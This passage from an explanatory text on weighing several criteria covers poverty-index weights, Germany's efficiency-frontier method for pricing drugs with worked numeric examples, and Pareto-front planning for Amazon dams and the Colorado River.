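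Here the weights also affect who counts as poor. A family deprived in every indicator of living standards, and in nothing else, has a score of exactly one third, which is enough to count as poor. If the weight on living standards falls to 30 per cent, the whole family drops out of the poverty count even though its circumstances are the same.

Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, tested the index under 231 alternative weightings, 21 of which they considered plausible. Some of the others gave one or two dimensions no weight. They compared 1,226 regions within countries and counted how many pairs of regions kept the same order as under the official weights. They also checked whether the same people were still classified as poor, since a change in weights can leave the poverty rate at 30 per cent while changing who many of the poor are.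 The results changed little across the 21 plausible weightings.

However, according to the Life Course Centre, Azpitarte, Gallegos and Yalonetzky found that comparisons using poverty measures of this type "can be highly sensitive" to the weights, the poverty cut-off and the formula. In the published version, *On the robustness of multidimensional counting poverty orderings* (2020), they object to testing a limited and arbitrary set of weights and propose dominance conditions instead. Alkire and colleagues had already responded to this kind of objection. They argue that there is no theoretical reason to expect a ranking to hold under every possible weighting, that dominance tests may leave policymakers with no answer, and that surveys are rarely large enough to apply such tests to more than three indicators.

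Both findings can be true because they concern different sets of weights. A ranking that holds under all 21 plausible weightings is useful to anyone who accepts that range, but people who would give health 80 per cent of the weight cannot tell from it whether the ranking holds under their own weights. Varying the weights also does not settle which indicators belong in the index. Alkire and colleagues found that dropping a single indicator could change poverty rates and regional rankings about as much as a reasonable change in the weights.

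## Pricing medicines in Germany without a price for health

Readers can learn from a poverty index even if they would have chosen other weights, but a health insurer has to settle on one price for each new drug. If the drug works better than existing treatments and costs more, its price implies a rate at which the insurer trades money for health. In 2007 the German parliament gave an institute the job of advising on such prices, but the institute declined to use a general rate.

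That institute was the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG, from its German initials), which assesses medical treatments. Sandmann, Mostardt and colleagues (2018), in *The efficiency-frontier approach for health economic evaluation versus cost-effectiveness thresholds*, trace IQWiG's task back to 1989, when German insurers began to pay a common price for drugs they considered equivalent. From 1996 newly marketed patented drugs were exempt, and in 2004 the exemption ended for those no better than older drugs. The 2007 law let the insurers' national association set a maximum price, on IQWiG's advice, for patented drugs that did bring an added benefit.

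### Why IQWiG declined to use a single rate

Health economists usually measure benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year that people rate half as good counts as half. An agency divides a new drug's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings, compared with the next best treatment, to get the *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio*. It then compares this ratio with a *threshold*, the most it will normally pay for one QALY. The threshold sets the same exchange rate between money and health for every disease. Sandmann and colleagues put the English threshold at £20,000 to £30,000. A drug that costs £10,000 more and adds 0.4 QALYs has a ratio of £25,000, in the middle of that range.

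Germany had no such threshold, and IQWiG's *General Methods for the Assessment of the Relation of Benefits to Costs* (2009) gives legal, ethical and methodological reasons for not creating one. By law, insurers may not deny their members a beneficial treatment because of cost alone. The law also required only a price ceiling within one area of treatment, and gave IQWiG no authority to set priorities between diseases. Sandmann and colleagues add that German insurers have no fixed annual budget and can raise contributions the following year, so paying for one drug need not mean cutting another.

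IQWiG's ethical concern was that using a single measure for all diseases involves judging how much it matters to treat one group of patients rather than another. It wanted to leave that judgement to the bodies the law had made responsible for it. It also doubted the methods researchers use to obtain the ratings behind QALYs. Researchers ask people how many years of life they would give up to be rid of a condition, or what risk of death they would accept for a cure, and the general public's answers may not hold for patients with a particular disease. IQWiG did allow QALYs for comparing treatments of the same disease, for instance when a drug prolongs life but has severe side effects.

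In *The IQWiG methodology paper version 1.0*, a comment on the January 2008 first draft of the method, the health economists Drummond and Rutten argued that the restriction to one disease at a time did not appear to come from the law, which told IQWiG to follow international standards in health economics. Rutten had briefly belonged to the panel of experts advising IQWiG but left because of the restrictions on its work.

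### How the frontier produces a price

IQWiG's alternative, the *efficiency frontier*, takes its exchange rate from the treatments that insurers already pay for. Suppose four drugs for a disease have the following benefits and costs per patient.

| Drug | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | €100 |
| B | 5 | €400 |
| C | 1 | €150 |
| D | 3 | €250 |

The analyst plots each drug with its cost on the horizontal axis and its benefit on the vertical axis. Untreated patients also have costs and health outcomes, so the analyst first subtracts these from the figures for every drug, which puts the option of no treatment at (0, 0).

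The next step is to discard the inefficient drugs. A dominates C because it is cheaper and works better. No single drug dominates D, but giving A to two thirds of patients and B to the rest would yield an average benefit of 3 for €200, which is €50 less than D costs. Health economists call this *extended dominance*, and it removes the same kind of option as the convex hull did for diagnostic tests. The lines from no treatment to A and from A to B form the frontier. A costs €50 per unit of benefit, and each further unit from B costs €100.

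A new drug with a benefit of 6 offers more benefit than anything on the frontier, so the analyst extends the last segment. At the rate between A and B, the extra unit over B is worth €100, which gives a maximum price of €500. IQWiG had also presented a stricter rule, which compares B with no treatment. B then costs €80 per unit, so six units come to €480. According to Drummond and Rutten, the 2008 draft also allowed extending the frontier from B at the frontier's lowest rate, here €50 per unit, which gives a price of €450.

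These amounts cover the whole cost of treating a patient, minus any savings. If €120 of the €500 pays for doctors' visits and tests, the drug itself may cost at most €380. Each step on the benefit scale must also represent the same gain for patients. If the step from 5 to 6 helps patients only half as much as each earlier step, treatment with the new drug may cost at most €50 more than treatment with B, instead of €100.

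IQWiG had reservations about discarding drugs such as D. Replacing D with a mixture of A and B would leave the patients who get A worse off, and surgical patients cannot alternate between two operations. Keeping D changes the price. If an analyst extends the line from D to B, the rate is €75 per unit and the new drug's maximum price is €475.

Sometimes there is no usable rate. Drummond and Rutten mention methotrexate, which was better and cheaper than earlier treatments for rheumatoid arthritis. If the best existing drug costs no more than leaving patients untreated, extending the line gives no sensible price. IQWiG expected such cases to be very rare and left them to decision-makers, who could use other criteria.

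### A rate inherited from old prices

An agency with a fixed threshold of €100 per unit of benefit would also pay €500 for the new drug. The frontier therefore sets an exchange rate, unlike the Welfare Footprint Institute, which leaves the rate open for pain. The frontier's rate follows from the prices of A and B and changes when they do, whereas somebody has to defend a fixed threshold.

| Cost of A and B | Maximum price, last segment | Maximum price, no-treatment rule | Maximum price, fixed threshold of €100 |
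|---|---|---|---|
| €100 and €400 | €500 | €480 | €500 |
| €40 and €400 | €520 | €480 | €440 |
| €10 and €40 | €50 | €48 | €140 |

In the second row, only A has become cheaper. B now costs €360 more than A for three more units, so the last segment has a rate of €120 per unit and the new drug's maximum price rises by €20. With a fixed threshold, the maximum falls by €60, because A is now better value than B and the new drug is compared with A instead. Its maximum is then A's €40 plus €400 for its four extra units.

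In the third row, both patents have expired and cheap copies have cut the costs by 90 per cent. Under the last-segment rule, the new drug can now cost only €10 more than B, even though patients gain as much from it as before and nobody has decided that their health is worth less.

Drummond and Rutten objected that past prices were set when nobody systematically considered efficiency, so a new drug that was poor value could win approval because the old ones were poor value too. An insurer might pay €100,000 for a QALY in one disease while refusing a treatment that would provide one for €10,000 in another. They also thought it unfair that patients with one disease would get new treatments sooner than patients with another.

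IQWiG answered that it had no mandate to compare diseases. It regarded the last segment of the efficiency frontier as evidence of what insurers were willing to pay only if they had set the price of the best existing drug after an economic evaluation. Even then, decision-makers would have to ask whether that willingness still held. *The efficiency frontier approach to economic evaluation of health-care interventions*, by Caro, Nord and colleagues (2010), who advised IQWiG on the method, likewise says that the plot does not set the maximum price automatically. However, a decision-maker who departs from the price it implies needs some other view of what health is worth.

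### One drug, several outcomes

Most drugs affect more than one health outcome. Unless the analyst can combine these outcomes in one measure, each gets its own frontier, and each frontier can imply a different price. Under the 2009 method, a price could be acceptable if there was at least one outcome, with more than marginal weight, on which it did not reduce efficiency. This rule is lenient because a drug's best outcome can justify a high price. Decision-makers could instead weight the outcomes and combine the prices accordingly.

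IQWiG first applied the method to four antidepressants, at the request of the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what statutory insurance covers. *Health economic evaluation of venlafaxine, duloxetine, bupropion, and mirtazapine* (2013) draws on 118 studies. It gives prices for *response*, which means symptoms fall by at least half, and *remission*, which means the patient no longer meets the criteria for depression. The brackets show the middle half of the results IQWiG got when it varied the uncertain inputs.

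| Drug | Current price | Price based on response | Price based on remission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venlafaxine | €92.57 | €40.91 (31.22–54.25) | €42.99 (35.33–83.04) |
| Mirtazapine | €46.46 | €24.28 (14.29–35.96) | €31.66 (20.68–44.90) |
| Duloxetine | €241.18 | €9.30 (0.35–21.95) | €30.66 (22.94–69.66) |
| Bupropion | €104.88 | €1.48 (0–8.29) | €2.93 (0–10.32) |

All four drugs were too expensive on both outcomes, so if only these two outcomes count, the main conclusion holds whatever their weights. Any weighting would put duloxetine's price between €9.30 and €30.66, a cut of at least 87 per cent.

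Duloxetine did badly because tricyclics, an older class of antidepressants, seemed to work slightly better and cost much less. Compared with a placebo, tricyclics multiplied the odds of remission by 1.82 and duloxetine by 1.72. Two months of treatment cost about €23 with tricyclics and €142 with duloxetine. But the remission estimate for tricyclics is uncertain, ranging from 1.17 to 2.68, and only one trial had compared them directly with a placebo on this outcome. The recommended prices of all four drugs were sensitive to this estimate.

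The missing outcomes could also have changed the result. IQWiG could not construct a frontier for patients who stopped treatment because of side effects, so the prices reflect benefits but not harms. This favours the tricyclics, which are cheap but need extra heart monitoring. Venlafaxine lay above the quality-of-life frontier, which could have justified its full price under the lenient rule, although the other two outcomes implied cutting that price by more than half. IQWiG drew no price from the quality-of-life frontier because it had no such data for the tricyclics or for agomelatine, another drug on the remission frontier.

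The studies lasted only about eight weeks on average, and IQWiG could not produce usable frontiers for a full year of treatment. IQWiG's *First health economic evaluation completed* (2013) nevertheless calls the exercise a successful test of the method. It also says that the weighting of benefits and harms was still under debate.

IQWiG had meanwhile tried two ways of obtaining such weights. In one, the *analytic hierarchy process*, people compare outcomes two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. An analyst calculates weights from the answers and checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, someone who considers remission twice as important as sleep, and sleep three times as important as appetite, should consider remission six times as important as appetite. *Integrating patients' views into health technology assessment* (Danner et al., 2011) describes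 IQWiG's pilot for depression, which included a workshop with twelve patients. IQWiG questioned physicians separately.

IQWiG's *Conjoint Analysis (CA)* (2014) describes the other pilot, which concerned chronic hepatitis C. Patients and healthcare professionals chose between treatments with different combinations of outcomes, and researchers inferred the weights from these choices. The trade magazine Monitor Versorgungsforschung (2012) regretted that the two pilots covered different diseases, which makes it hard to tell whether the methods would produce the same weights.

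In *How do patients with primary hypertension assess different endpoints of their treatment?*, Dintsios and Chernyak (2026) derived more recent weights from pairwise comparisons by 26 German patients with high blood pressure. Stroke received a weight of 0.320, death 0.297, heart attack 0.202, heart failure 0.119 and side effects 0.062. Stroke may rank first because the patients fear disability slightly more than death, but with so few patients the gap could be due to chance. To use such weights in setting a price, an analyst also has to know how large a change in each risk they refer to, as in the earlier example of the job seeker's salary.

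### Twenty objections and the replies to them

The method was unpopular with economists from the start. According to Monitor Versorgungsforschung, 29 leading German health economists rejected it as scientifically untenable in October 2009. Sandmann and three colleagues later collected 20 different objections from 39 publications and the comments of eight organisations, including five drug companies. Three of the four had worked on IQWiG's antidepressant report.

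Sandmann and colleagues judged 11 of the objections technically valid, meaning that they describe the method correctly. Nine of the 11 also apply to fixed thresholds. The other two are that the frontier uses no outside threshold and that its results depend on the prices of existing drugs. Sandmann and colleagues consider both intended features.

The count makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Some of the 20 objections are hardly faults, such as the complaint that the method avoids denying people effective drugs on economic grounds. The two that remain are central to the economists' case, because together they mean the value of a health gain depends on what somebody once charged for another drug.

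Critics feared that companies would manipulate the frontier by changing the prices of older drugs. Sandmann and colleagues reply that a company would have to know in advance which price would put its drug on the right part of the frontier, and that it has no reason to sacrifice profit to help a competitor. This is persuasive when different companies own the drugs, but a company that sells both A and the new drug might still gain from cutting A's price if it loses little on A.

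Critics say the method ignores the cost of research, and Sandmann and colleagues rightly reply that fixed thresholds ignore it too. However, the frontier can penalise a new drug more heavily when its rivals are cheap copies, as the prices of €50 and €140 showed. Sandmann and colleagues accept that disease areas with cheap copies may be at a disadvantage unless decision-makers consider research costs separately.

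Drummond and Rutten had also predicted that constructing frontiers would take a lot of work. Sandmann and colleagues say the same of any evaluation that compares many treatments. The antidepressant report took almost four years, although IQWiG expected later ones to go faster.

Sandmann and colleagues respond to the differences between diseases by arguing that capping prices in one area frees money for others. They concede that the slope in a given area may be an accident of history, but they do not explain why the price of a QALY should be ten times as high in one disease as in another. Their suggestion to use both methods together is more promising, because a threshold would show what the money could achieve elsewhere and the frontier would show how the drug compares with its rivals.

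### Which method would pay more

In *Reimbursement prices of new, innovative medicines in Germany*, Gandjour (2025), a health economist who had once sat on IQWiG's scientific advisory board, estimated how prices would differ under the frontier, a QALY threshold and Germany's current negotiations. For the frontier, he used the rule that compares the best existing drug with no treatment.

An earlier analysis of 106 drugs had found that negotiators paid on average 68 per cent more for a drug with a "considerable" added benefit than for the existing treatment. Gandjour took "considerable" to mean at least a 15 per cent lower risk of death or a 30 per cent lower risk of severe symptoms. He assumed that half of medical progress comes from outside the health system, for example from better living conditions. On that assumption, existing treatments produce only half of their apparent benefit, so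 a new drug's added benefit is twice as large relative to theirs. The frontier therefore allows a premium of 30 per cent for the lower risk of death and 60 per cent for the lower risk of severe symptoms.

Gandjour concludes that negotiated premiums are roughly 10 to 40 per cent higher than under the frontier, which matches the gaps of 8 and 38 percentage points. The full negotiated price of 168 is 5 to 29 per cent higher than the frontier prices of 160 and 130. For the rare drugs with a "major" benefit, the frontier price is at least as high as the negotiated one.

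He then compared the frontier with a threshold set at the average cost of a QALY in the German health system. The average includes inefficient treatments, which the frontier excludes. International estimates of waste range from 20 to 33 per cent of health spending, so he put the average 25 to 50 per cent above the frontier. Another possible threshold is the marginal cost of a QALY, which reflects the health that other patients lose when insurers pay for a new drug. Gandjour had previously estimated this at €88,107 per life year.

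| Method | Cost per life year or QALY gained | Yearly price of a drug that adds 0.1 QALYs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the marginal cost | About €90,000 | €9,000 |
| Threshold at the average cost | €24,000–33,000 | €2,400–3,300 |
| Negotiation | €20,000–30,000 | €2,000–3,000 |
| Frontier, no-treatment rule | €16,000–25,000 | €1,600–2,500 |

The order of the last three rows is fragile because it depends on the assumption about medical progress, on international figures for waste, and on an indirect comparison of negotiation with thresholds, made through the frontier. Individual negotiated premiums for a considerable benefit also range from 20 to more than 100 per cent. The first two rows use the same method but differ by a factor of about three, a far larger gap. Choosing between an average and a marginal threshold therefore matters more here than choosing between a threshold and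 the frontier. Gandjour points out that drug companies could gain by campaigning for a threshold based on marginal cost.

### From the frontier to conventional ratios

The frontier never became the basis for setting German drug prices. The AMNOG law took effect in 2011, while IQWiG was still working on the antidepressants, and the results no longer directly affected prices. Under the rules as Gandjour described them in late 2024, a company may set its own price for the first six months after launch. Meanwhile, the authorities assess whether the drug has an added benefit, and the company and the insurers then negotiate. If they cannot agree, an arbitration board decides. Either side can afterwards ask IQWiG for a cost-effectiveness analysis as a basis for new negotiations.

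According to Gandjour, neither insurers nor companies had requested an analysis since 2011. Sandmann and colleagues think the incentives explain this. When a drug has no proven added benefit, insurers already get a low price, because the law caps the price at that of the existing treatment. A company that requests an analysis has to pay for it and may end up with a lower price. Gandjour adds that insurers may not want a formula to limit their freedom to negotiate.

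Luhnen, Schwalm and colleagues report in *Welchen Informationsgewinn bringt eine Kosten-Nutzen-Bewertung durch das IQWiG?* (2016) that Belgium's health care research centre had used the frontier in two evaluations. There it is used only to identify the most cost-effective of the available treatments, which does not require extending the last segment to price a new one.

In December 2022 IQWiG itself moved to conventional incremental cost-effectiveness ratios, including cost per QALY. Gandjour calls this a significant shift but gives no reason for it. He still treats a German threshold as something policymakers might adopt, and notes that nobody can judge a cost per QALY without one. A drug that costs €40,000 per QALY would be too expensive by his average threshold but good value by his marginal one.

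## Planning dams and rivers for parties who disagree

No single body decides where to dam a river that crosses several countries. Each government can build on its own territory, and the damage may appear far downstream in another country. An analyst who chose weights for electricity, fish and sediment would be taking sides, so some planners compute the whole Pareto front and show it to all the parties.

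### Dams in the Amazon

Flecker, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, did this for the largest river basin in the world. They counted 158 dams that were operating or under construction and another 351 proposed ones. An option in their study is a set of dams, which they scored on the electricity it could generate and on five environmental criteria:

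- *Connectivity* falls as dams break the river network into separate pieces, which blocks migratory fish and riverboats.
- *Sediment transport* is the mass of sediment that the rivers still carry each year. It builds and fertilises the floodplains.
- *Flow regulation* measures how much of a year's flow the reservoirs hold back.
- *Fish diversity threat* is higher for dams in areas with many species, particularly species that live nowhere else.
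- *Greenhouse gas emissions* come from the reservoirs. Per unit of electricity, they differ more than a hundredfold between dams.

Flecker and colleagues compared the dams that countries had built with the best sets they could have built from all 509 sites. From 1914, when the first dam went up, until 2012, the Amazon lost less than 10 per cent of its connectivity. Then three very large dams, two on the Madeira River and one on the Xingu, increased fragmentation by nearly 40 per cent within a decade. Coordinated planning could have produced up to four times as much hydropower with the same loss of connectivity.

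On the other four criteria, the actual dams are much closer to the front. Flecker and colleagues also compared electricity with only one environmental criterion at a time, so a single plan could not have achieved all the gains. They did not include construction costs or the distance to customers. The fourfold figure therefore shows what was possible on two criteria, and a planner with a budget might have had good reasons to build elsewhere.

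Optimising a plan for one environmental criterion can make it much worse on another. A dam high in the Andes cuts off only a short stretch of river, so plans that protect connectivity include many such dams. But Andean rivers supply most of the Amazon's nutrient-rich sediment, so plans that protect sediment rarely include these dams. About 60 per cent of the proposed dams appear in every optimal plan for some environmental criterion and in no optimal plan for another.

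When Flecker and colleagues used all six criteria together, few dams appeared in most of the optimal plans. They found about 30 optimal plans for a target of 80 gigawatts, with very different environmental effects. They suggest using the front as a first filter to identify especially harmful dams. In Mongabay's *AI model shows how Amazon dams can be made less environmentally damaging* (2022), Carla Gomes, one of the researchers, says that the model does not replace field work with traditional communities.

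The filter relies on how often each dam appears in plans on the front. A part of the front with hundreds of nearly identical plans therefore counts hundreds of times, whether or not anyone wants such a plan. The share of weightings in the comparison of animal welfare reforms has a similar weakness.

### Computing a front without listing every plan

The 509 dams can be combined in 2⁵⁰⁹ ways, or about 10¹⁵³, far too many for any computer to score. Wu, Gomes-Selman and colleagues, in *Efficiently Approximating the Pareto Frontier*, avoided scoring every combination by using the shape of a river. Tributaries join and never split, so the network is a tree with its root at the river's mouth. A computer can start at the headwaters, find the best partial plans for each tributary, and combine them wherever two branches meet. Building a solution from solved parts in this way is called *dynamic programming*.

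Suppose two tributaries, each 80 kilometres long, meet at a junction. Each has one possible dam site at its lower end and another further up. The table gives the energy from each partial plan, followed by the kilometres of tributary that a fish could still reach from the junction.

| Dams built | Left tributary | Right tributary |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 80) | (0, 80) |
| Upper only | (5, 60) | (2, 30) |
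| Lower only | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Both | (8, 0) | (6, 0) |

On each tributary, building only the lower dam is dominated by building both dams, since the lower dam alone blocks all the fish. The computer discards that partial plan and keeps the other three, so at the junction it scores 3 × 3 = 9 combinations instead of 16. Three of these are dominated. For instance, building only the right tributary's upper dam, which gives (2, 110), is dominated by building only the left tributary's upper dam, which gives (5, 140). The computer passes the remaining six plans downstream and repeats the process at the next junction.

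Discarding a dominated partial plan is safe. Replacing it with the partial plan that dominates it cannot lower the basin's total on any criterion, whatever the countries build elsewhere. This is because a tributary's scores are multiplied by a number that is never negative, such as the share of sediment that gets past the next dam, before they are added to the total.

The order in which the computer combines branches strongly affects how long the calculation takes. In the model built by Wu and colleagues, 44 branches meet at the root of the Amazon tree, too many to combine at once. They therefore redrew each tree so that no more than two branches meet at any point, which lets the computer discard plans sooner. For the western Amazon, this cut an exact calculation from more than a day to under three seconds.

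Even after this pruning, the number of undominated plans can grow exponentially with the size of the river. Wu and colleagues therefore offer an approximate method. For every undominated plan, the method's list is guaranteed to include a plan with at least 1 − ε times that plan's score on every criterion. If ε is 0.1 and an undominated plan generates 80 gigawatts and leaves 300 kilometres of open river, the list includes a plan with at least 72 gigawatts and 270 kilometres.

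To achieve this, the computer rounds scores down as it moves downstream, so that plans with nearly equal scores become ties and it can keep just one of them. The rounding steps are small enough that no plan loses more than a fraction ε of its score on any criterion. Suppose a plan p is on the true front but missing from the list. The computer must have kept some plan q whose rounded scores are at least as high as p's. On every criterion, then,

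true score of q ≥ rounded score of q ≥ rounded score of p ≥ (1 − ε) × true score of p.

For a river with n regions whose individual scores stay within fixed limits, and with m criteria, the number of plans on the list is at most proportional to (n/ε)ᵐ. For the whole Amazon, with energy, connectivity and earthquake risk as criteria, the method took about 1.7 hours at ε = 0.1 and found 19,955 plans. At ε = 0.25 it took about a minute and found 1,976.

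A common alternative is *evolutionary search*. The computer starts with random plans, combines and alters them, keeps the undominated ones and repeats this for many generations. When Wu and colleagues tried a well-known version, NSGA-II, it was about as accurate as their own method at ε = 0.1 but took longer. It also gave no guarantee, so a user cannot tell whether a gap in its front is real or the search has missed some plans.

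Evolutionary search applies to more problems, however. Dynamic programming on a river works only if each criterion can be calculated branch by branch, whereas evolutionary search needs only a simulation that can score any plan. It is therefore suitable for deciding how to run reservoirs month by month, when today's release affects what is possible next year.

### Why more criteria produce longer fronts

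Each added criterion is another on which an option might beat a rival. Barring exact ties, adding criteria can therefore put options on the Pareto front but cannot remove any.

The effect is easy to calculate for random options with independent criteria. Rank 1,000 options from best to worst on the first criterion. Only an option ranked above another can dominate it. With two criteria, the option in place i is undominated if it has the best second score among the first i, which has a probability of 1/i. The expected size of the front is therefore

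1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5.

*On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* gives the same sum. With three criteria, the option in place i is on the front only if it is on the two-criterion front of the first i options. That two-criterion front has 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i members on average, so the probability that the option is on it is this sum divided by i. Adding these probabilities for all 1,000 places gives an average of about 29 options on the three-criterion front. Repeating the step gives the figures for more criteria.

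| Number of criteria | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number undominated out of 1,000 | 7 | 29 | 76 | 270 | 765 |

For a large number n of options and a fixed number d of criteria, the expected size of the front is close to (log n)ᵈ⁻¹/(d − 1)!, using natural logarithms. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, let the number of criteria grow as well and proved that dominance stops eliminating any options once that number rises well above 2.9 log n. For 1,000 options, this threshold is about 20 criteria, and only about one option would be dominated at that point.

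Real criteria are rarely independent. The Pareto front contains fewer options if those that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, and more if the criteria conflict, as energy and free-flowing rivers do. In *Boosting Efficiency for Computing the Pareto Frontier on Tree Structured Networks*, Gomes-Selman, Shi and colleagues computed exact fronts for the Marañón, a tributary basin in the Andes with just over 100 dam sites.

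| Criteria | Plans on the front | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, sediment | 25,732 | 1 minute |
| Energy, sediment, connectivity | 283,898 | 9 minutes |
| Energy, sediment, connectivity, earthquake risk | 23,364,120 | 9 days |

These times already reflect a much faster way of discarding dominated plans. With two criteria, the computer sorts the plans by the first and goes down the list, keeping a plan only if its second score beats the last kept plan's. With more criteria, it splits the list in half, discards the dominated plans in each half, and then checks the weaker half against the stronger. For energy and connectivity in the whole Amazon, this cut computing time from about five hours to about four minutes.

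Nobody can look through 23 million plans, so faster computers do not solve the reader's problem. A minister who receives all those plans is hardly better off than one who receives a list of dam sites.

### Displaying and shortening a front

An analyst can display a front in slices by plotting energy against connectivity and drawing one curve for plans that preserve at least 200 million tonnes of sediment a year, another for at least 300 million, and so on. The curves look like the lines on a contour map, and they never cross because every plan that meets a stricter requirement also meets the looser ones. The analyst can use sliders to set minimum levels for a fourth and fifth criterion, and the curves move inwards as these levels rise.

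A *parallel-coordinate plot* gives each criterion its own vertical axis and draws each plan as a line that crosses every axis at its score. Two lines that cross between neighbouring axes show a trade-off, since one plan is better on the first criterion and the other on the second. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, point out that these plots become cluttered when there are many plans. Highlighting the best plan for each criterion makes the plots easier to read, but these plans are extreme and may suit nobody.

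Gomes-Selman and colleagues let users set limits on each axis and hide every plan outside them. In one example, limits on four criteria reduced an approximate front for the Amazon to 1,440 plans. Rival parties may find this easier than agreeing on weights, because each can state the least it will accept on the criteria it cares about. If no plan is left, they learn that their demands are incompatible. Limits can leave an unsupported plan as the winner, as they did for the tenant who refused any flat scoring below 2.

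Another approach is to group similar plans and show one from each group. Osika and colleagues warn that plans with similar scores may involve quite different decisions. Two sets of dams might produce the same electricity and trap the same sediment while flooding different people's land. Showing only one of them would hide the choice that local residents care about most.

### Choosing a short representative list

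*Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) compares three ways to choose a fixed number of options from a front. The first two measure the distance between options by adding up the differences in their scores.

- *Uniformity* makes the two most similar options on the list as different as possible.
- *Coverage* makes sure that no option left off the list is far from one that is on it. (This is a different idea from a coverage set, which contains a best option for every weighting.)
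- *Directed coverage*, their own proposal, counts only the criteria on which the omitted option is better than the listed one. A listed option that is better everywhere else should not be penalised for being different.

The three measures give different results for the flats A (9, 1), B (4, 4) and C (1, 9) when two are to be listed. A and C are the best pair on uniformity because they are 16 apart. All three pairs are the same on coverage, because the omitted flat is always 8 away from the nearest listed one. A and C are also the best pair on directed coverage, because the omitted flat, B, is better than A only by 3 points of quiet. If C were omitted instead, it would be 5 points quieter than B.

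Boehmer and Wittmann test the three measures against five axioms. One of these, *monotonicity*, requires that an option on the list not lose its place because it has improved. Uniformity and coverage both violate it. Suppose three of four plans are to be listed, and the plans are P (0, 20), Q (8, 9), R (10, 8) and S (20, 0). Uniformity lists P, Q and S, because Q is at least 19 away from both P and S, while R is only 18 away from S. If engineers improve Q to (8, 11), it is only 17 away from P, and uniformity replaces it with R. Directed coverage lists R at first and switches to Q after the improvement.

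A second axiom, *ε-split-proofness*, requires that splitting one option into two nearly identical ones not disrupt the list. *Extremism monotonicity* concerns options that become more extreme. *Standout consistency* and *outlier consistency* each guarantee certain options with unusual trade-offs a place on the list.

| Axiom | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | No | No | Yes |
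| ε-split-proofness | Yes | No | No |
| Extremism monotonicity | Yes | No | No |
| Standout consistency | No | No | Yes |
| Outlier consistency | No | Yes | No |

Every measure fails at least three of the five. When Boehmer and Wittmann tested the three measures in experiments, they produced clearly different lists, and the options selected using directed coverage had slightly better scores overall. Boehmer and Wittmann also proved that finding the best list by uniformity or coverage is computationally hard (NP-hard) once there are three criteria, although fast methods exist for two.

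The differences between the lists matter more to parties in a dispute than the small gain in scores. Whoever picks the measure affects whose favourite plan the others see. A one-plan list chosen by coverage would contain B, the compromise, while a two-plan list chosen by uniformity would leave it out. A mediator could reduce this influence by letting each party add one plan of its own.

### A better total can be worse for one country

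Governments usually plan dams nationally, so Flecker and colleagues compared the basin-wide front with the result of each country planning well on its own. They assumed every country would develop the same share of its proposed hydropower. With half of the total potential developed, dams planned separately would trap substantially more sediment than dams planned jointly.

The savings come from choosing different sites for dams. When Flecker and colleagues optimised for energy and sediment within the Tapajós basin in Brazil, 70 of its 144 proposed dams appeared in at least half of the optimal plans. When they optimised for the whole Amazon, 142 did, because the Tapajós carries little sediment. In the western Amazon, close to the Andes, the same change reduced the number from 36 of 114 proposed dams to 21.

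Joint planning for sediment would thus put more dams on the Tapajós and fewer near the Andes. People along the Tapajós would bear the effects of the dams, and the Andean countries would give up electricity. The criteria are totals for the whole basin, so a plan can be on the front even if it leaves one country worse off than it would be under its own national plan. That country has good reason to refuse unless the others compensate it. Flecker and colleagues say that cooperation needs agreements and ways to enforce them, and that the existing treaty organisation has not done enough to improve joint assessments.

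An analyst could score each plan separately for each country, so that a total doesn't hide any country's loss. But six criteria for each of the four countries in this comparison would make 24 in all, more than enough for almost all of 1,000 random options to be undominated. The front would be fair to every party but rule out hardly any plans.

### The Colorado River after 2026

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. The rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, were due to expire at the end of 2026. The four states of the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the three of the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) had to agree on who would use less water as the river shrank.

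The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the large dams, put a planning tool online that let states, tribes and other groups design their own rules for releasing water from Lake Powell and cutting deliveries from Lake Mead. The tool simulated these rules under many possible sequences of wet and dry years and showed the results on several criteria, such as reservoir levels and shortages. University researchers working with the agency had also used evolutionary search to generate candidate rules for Lake Mead.

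The states still did not agree. In June 2026, during the river's worst water year on record, the Bureau of Reclamation announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the deadlock continued (Myskow 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). The federal government published its final environmental impact statement at the end of July. Responses ranged from "draconian" to "disappointed" (Cohen 2026, *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*). *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* (Bolster 2026) described the plan as cutting supplies to the Lower Basin while leaving reductions in the Upper Basin voluntary.

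On 21 August the Interior Department (2026) announced a ten-year framework and separate operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028. The framework leaves much of the trade-off open because it sets only a broad range within which the government will write future rules for the reservoirs. The guidelines settle the trade-off for those two years only, so the same parties will face the question again before 2029.

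The Colorado parties did not agree, so the case gives no evidence that seeing the trade-offs helps rivals to agree, but it does not show that the tool was useless. The Interior Department says that the guidelines include ideas from both basins and from tribes, and simulations may have helped to remove poor proposals early. To measure such an effect, researchers would need to compare similar negotiations with and without a front, which would be difficult for a river involving seven states and 30 tribes. The Amazon study does not test the effect because it analysed possible plans, not a negotiation.

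### Bargaining over criteria and models

A sceptic could argue that computing a front only moves the dispute to an earlier stage. Parties who know that only plans on the front will be kept can bargain over what goes into it. Since a new criterion can only add plans to the front, a party whose favourite plan is dominated can get it onto the front by proposing a criterion on which that plan beats the ones that dominate it.

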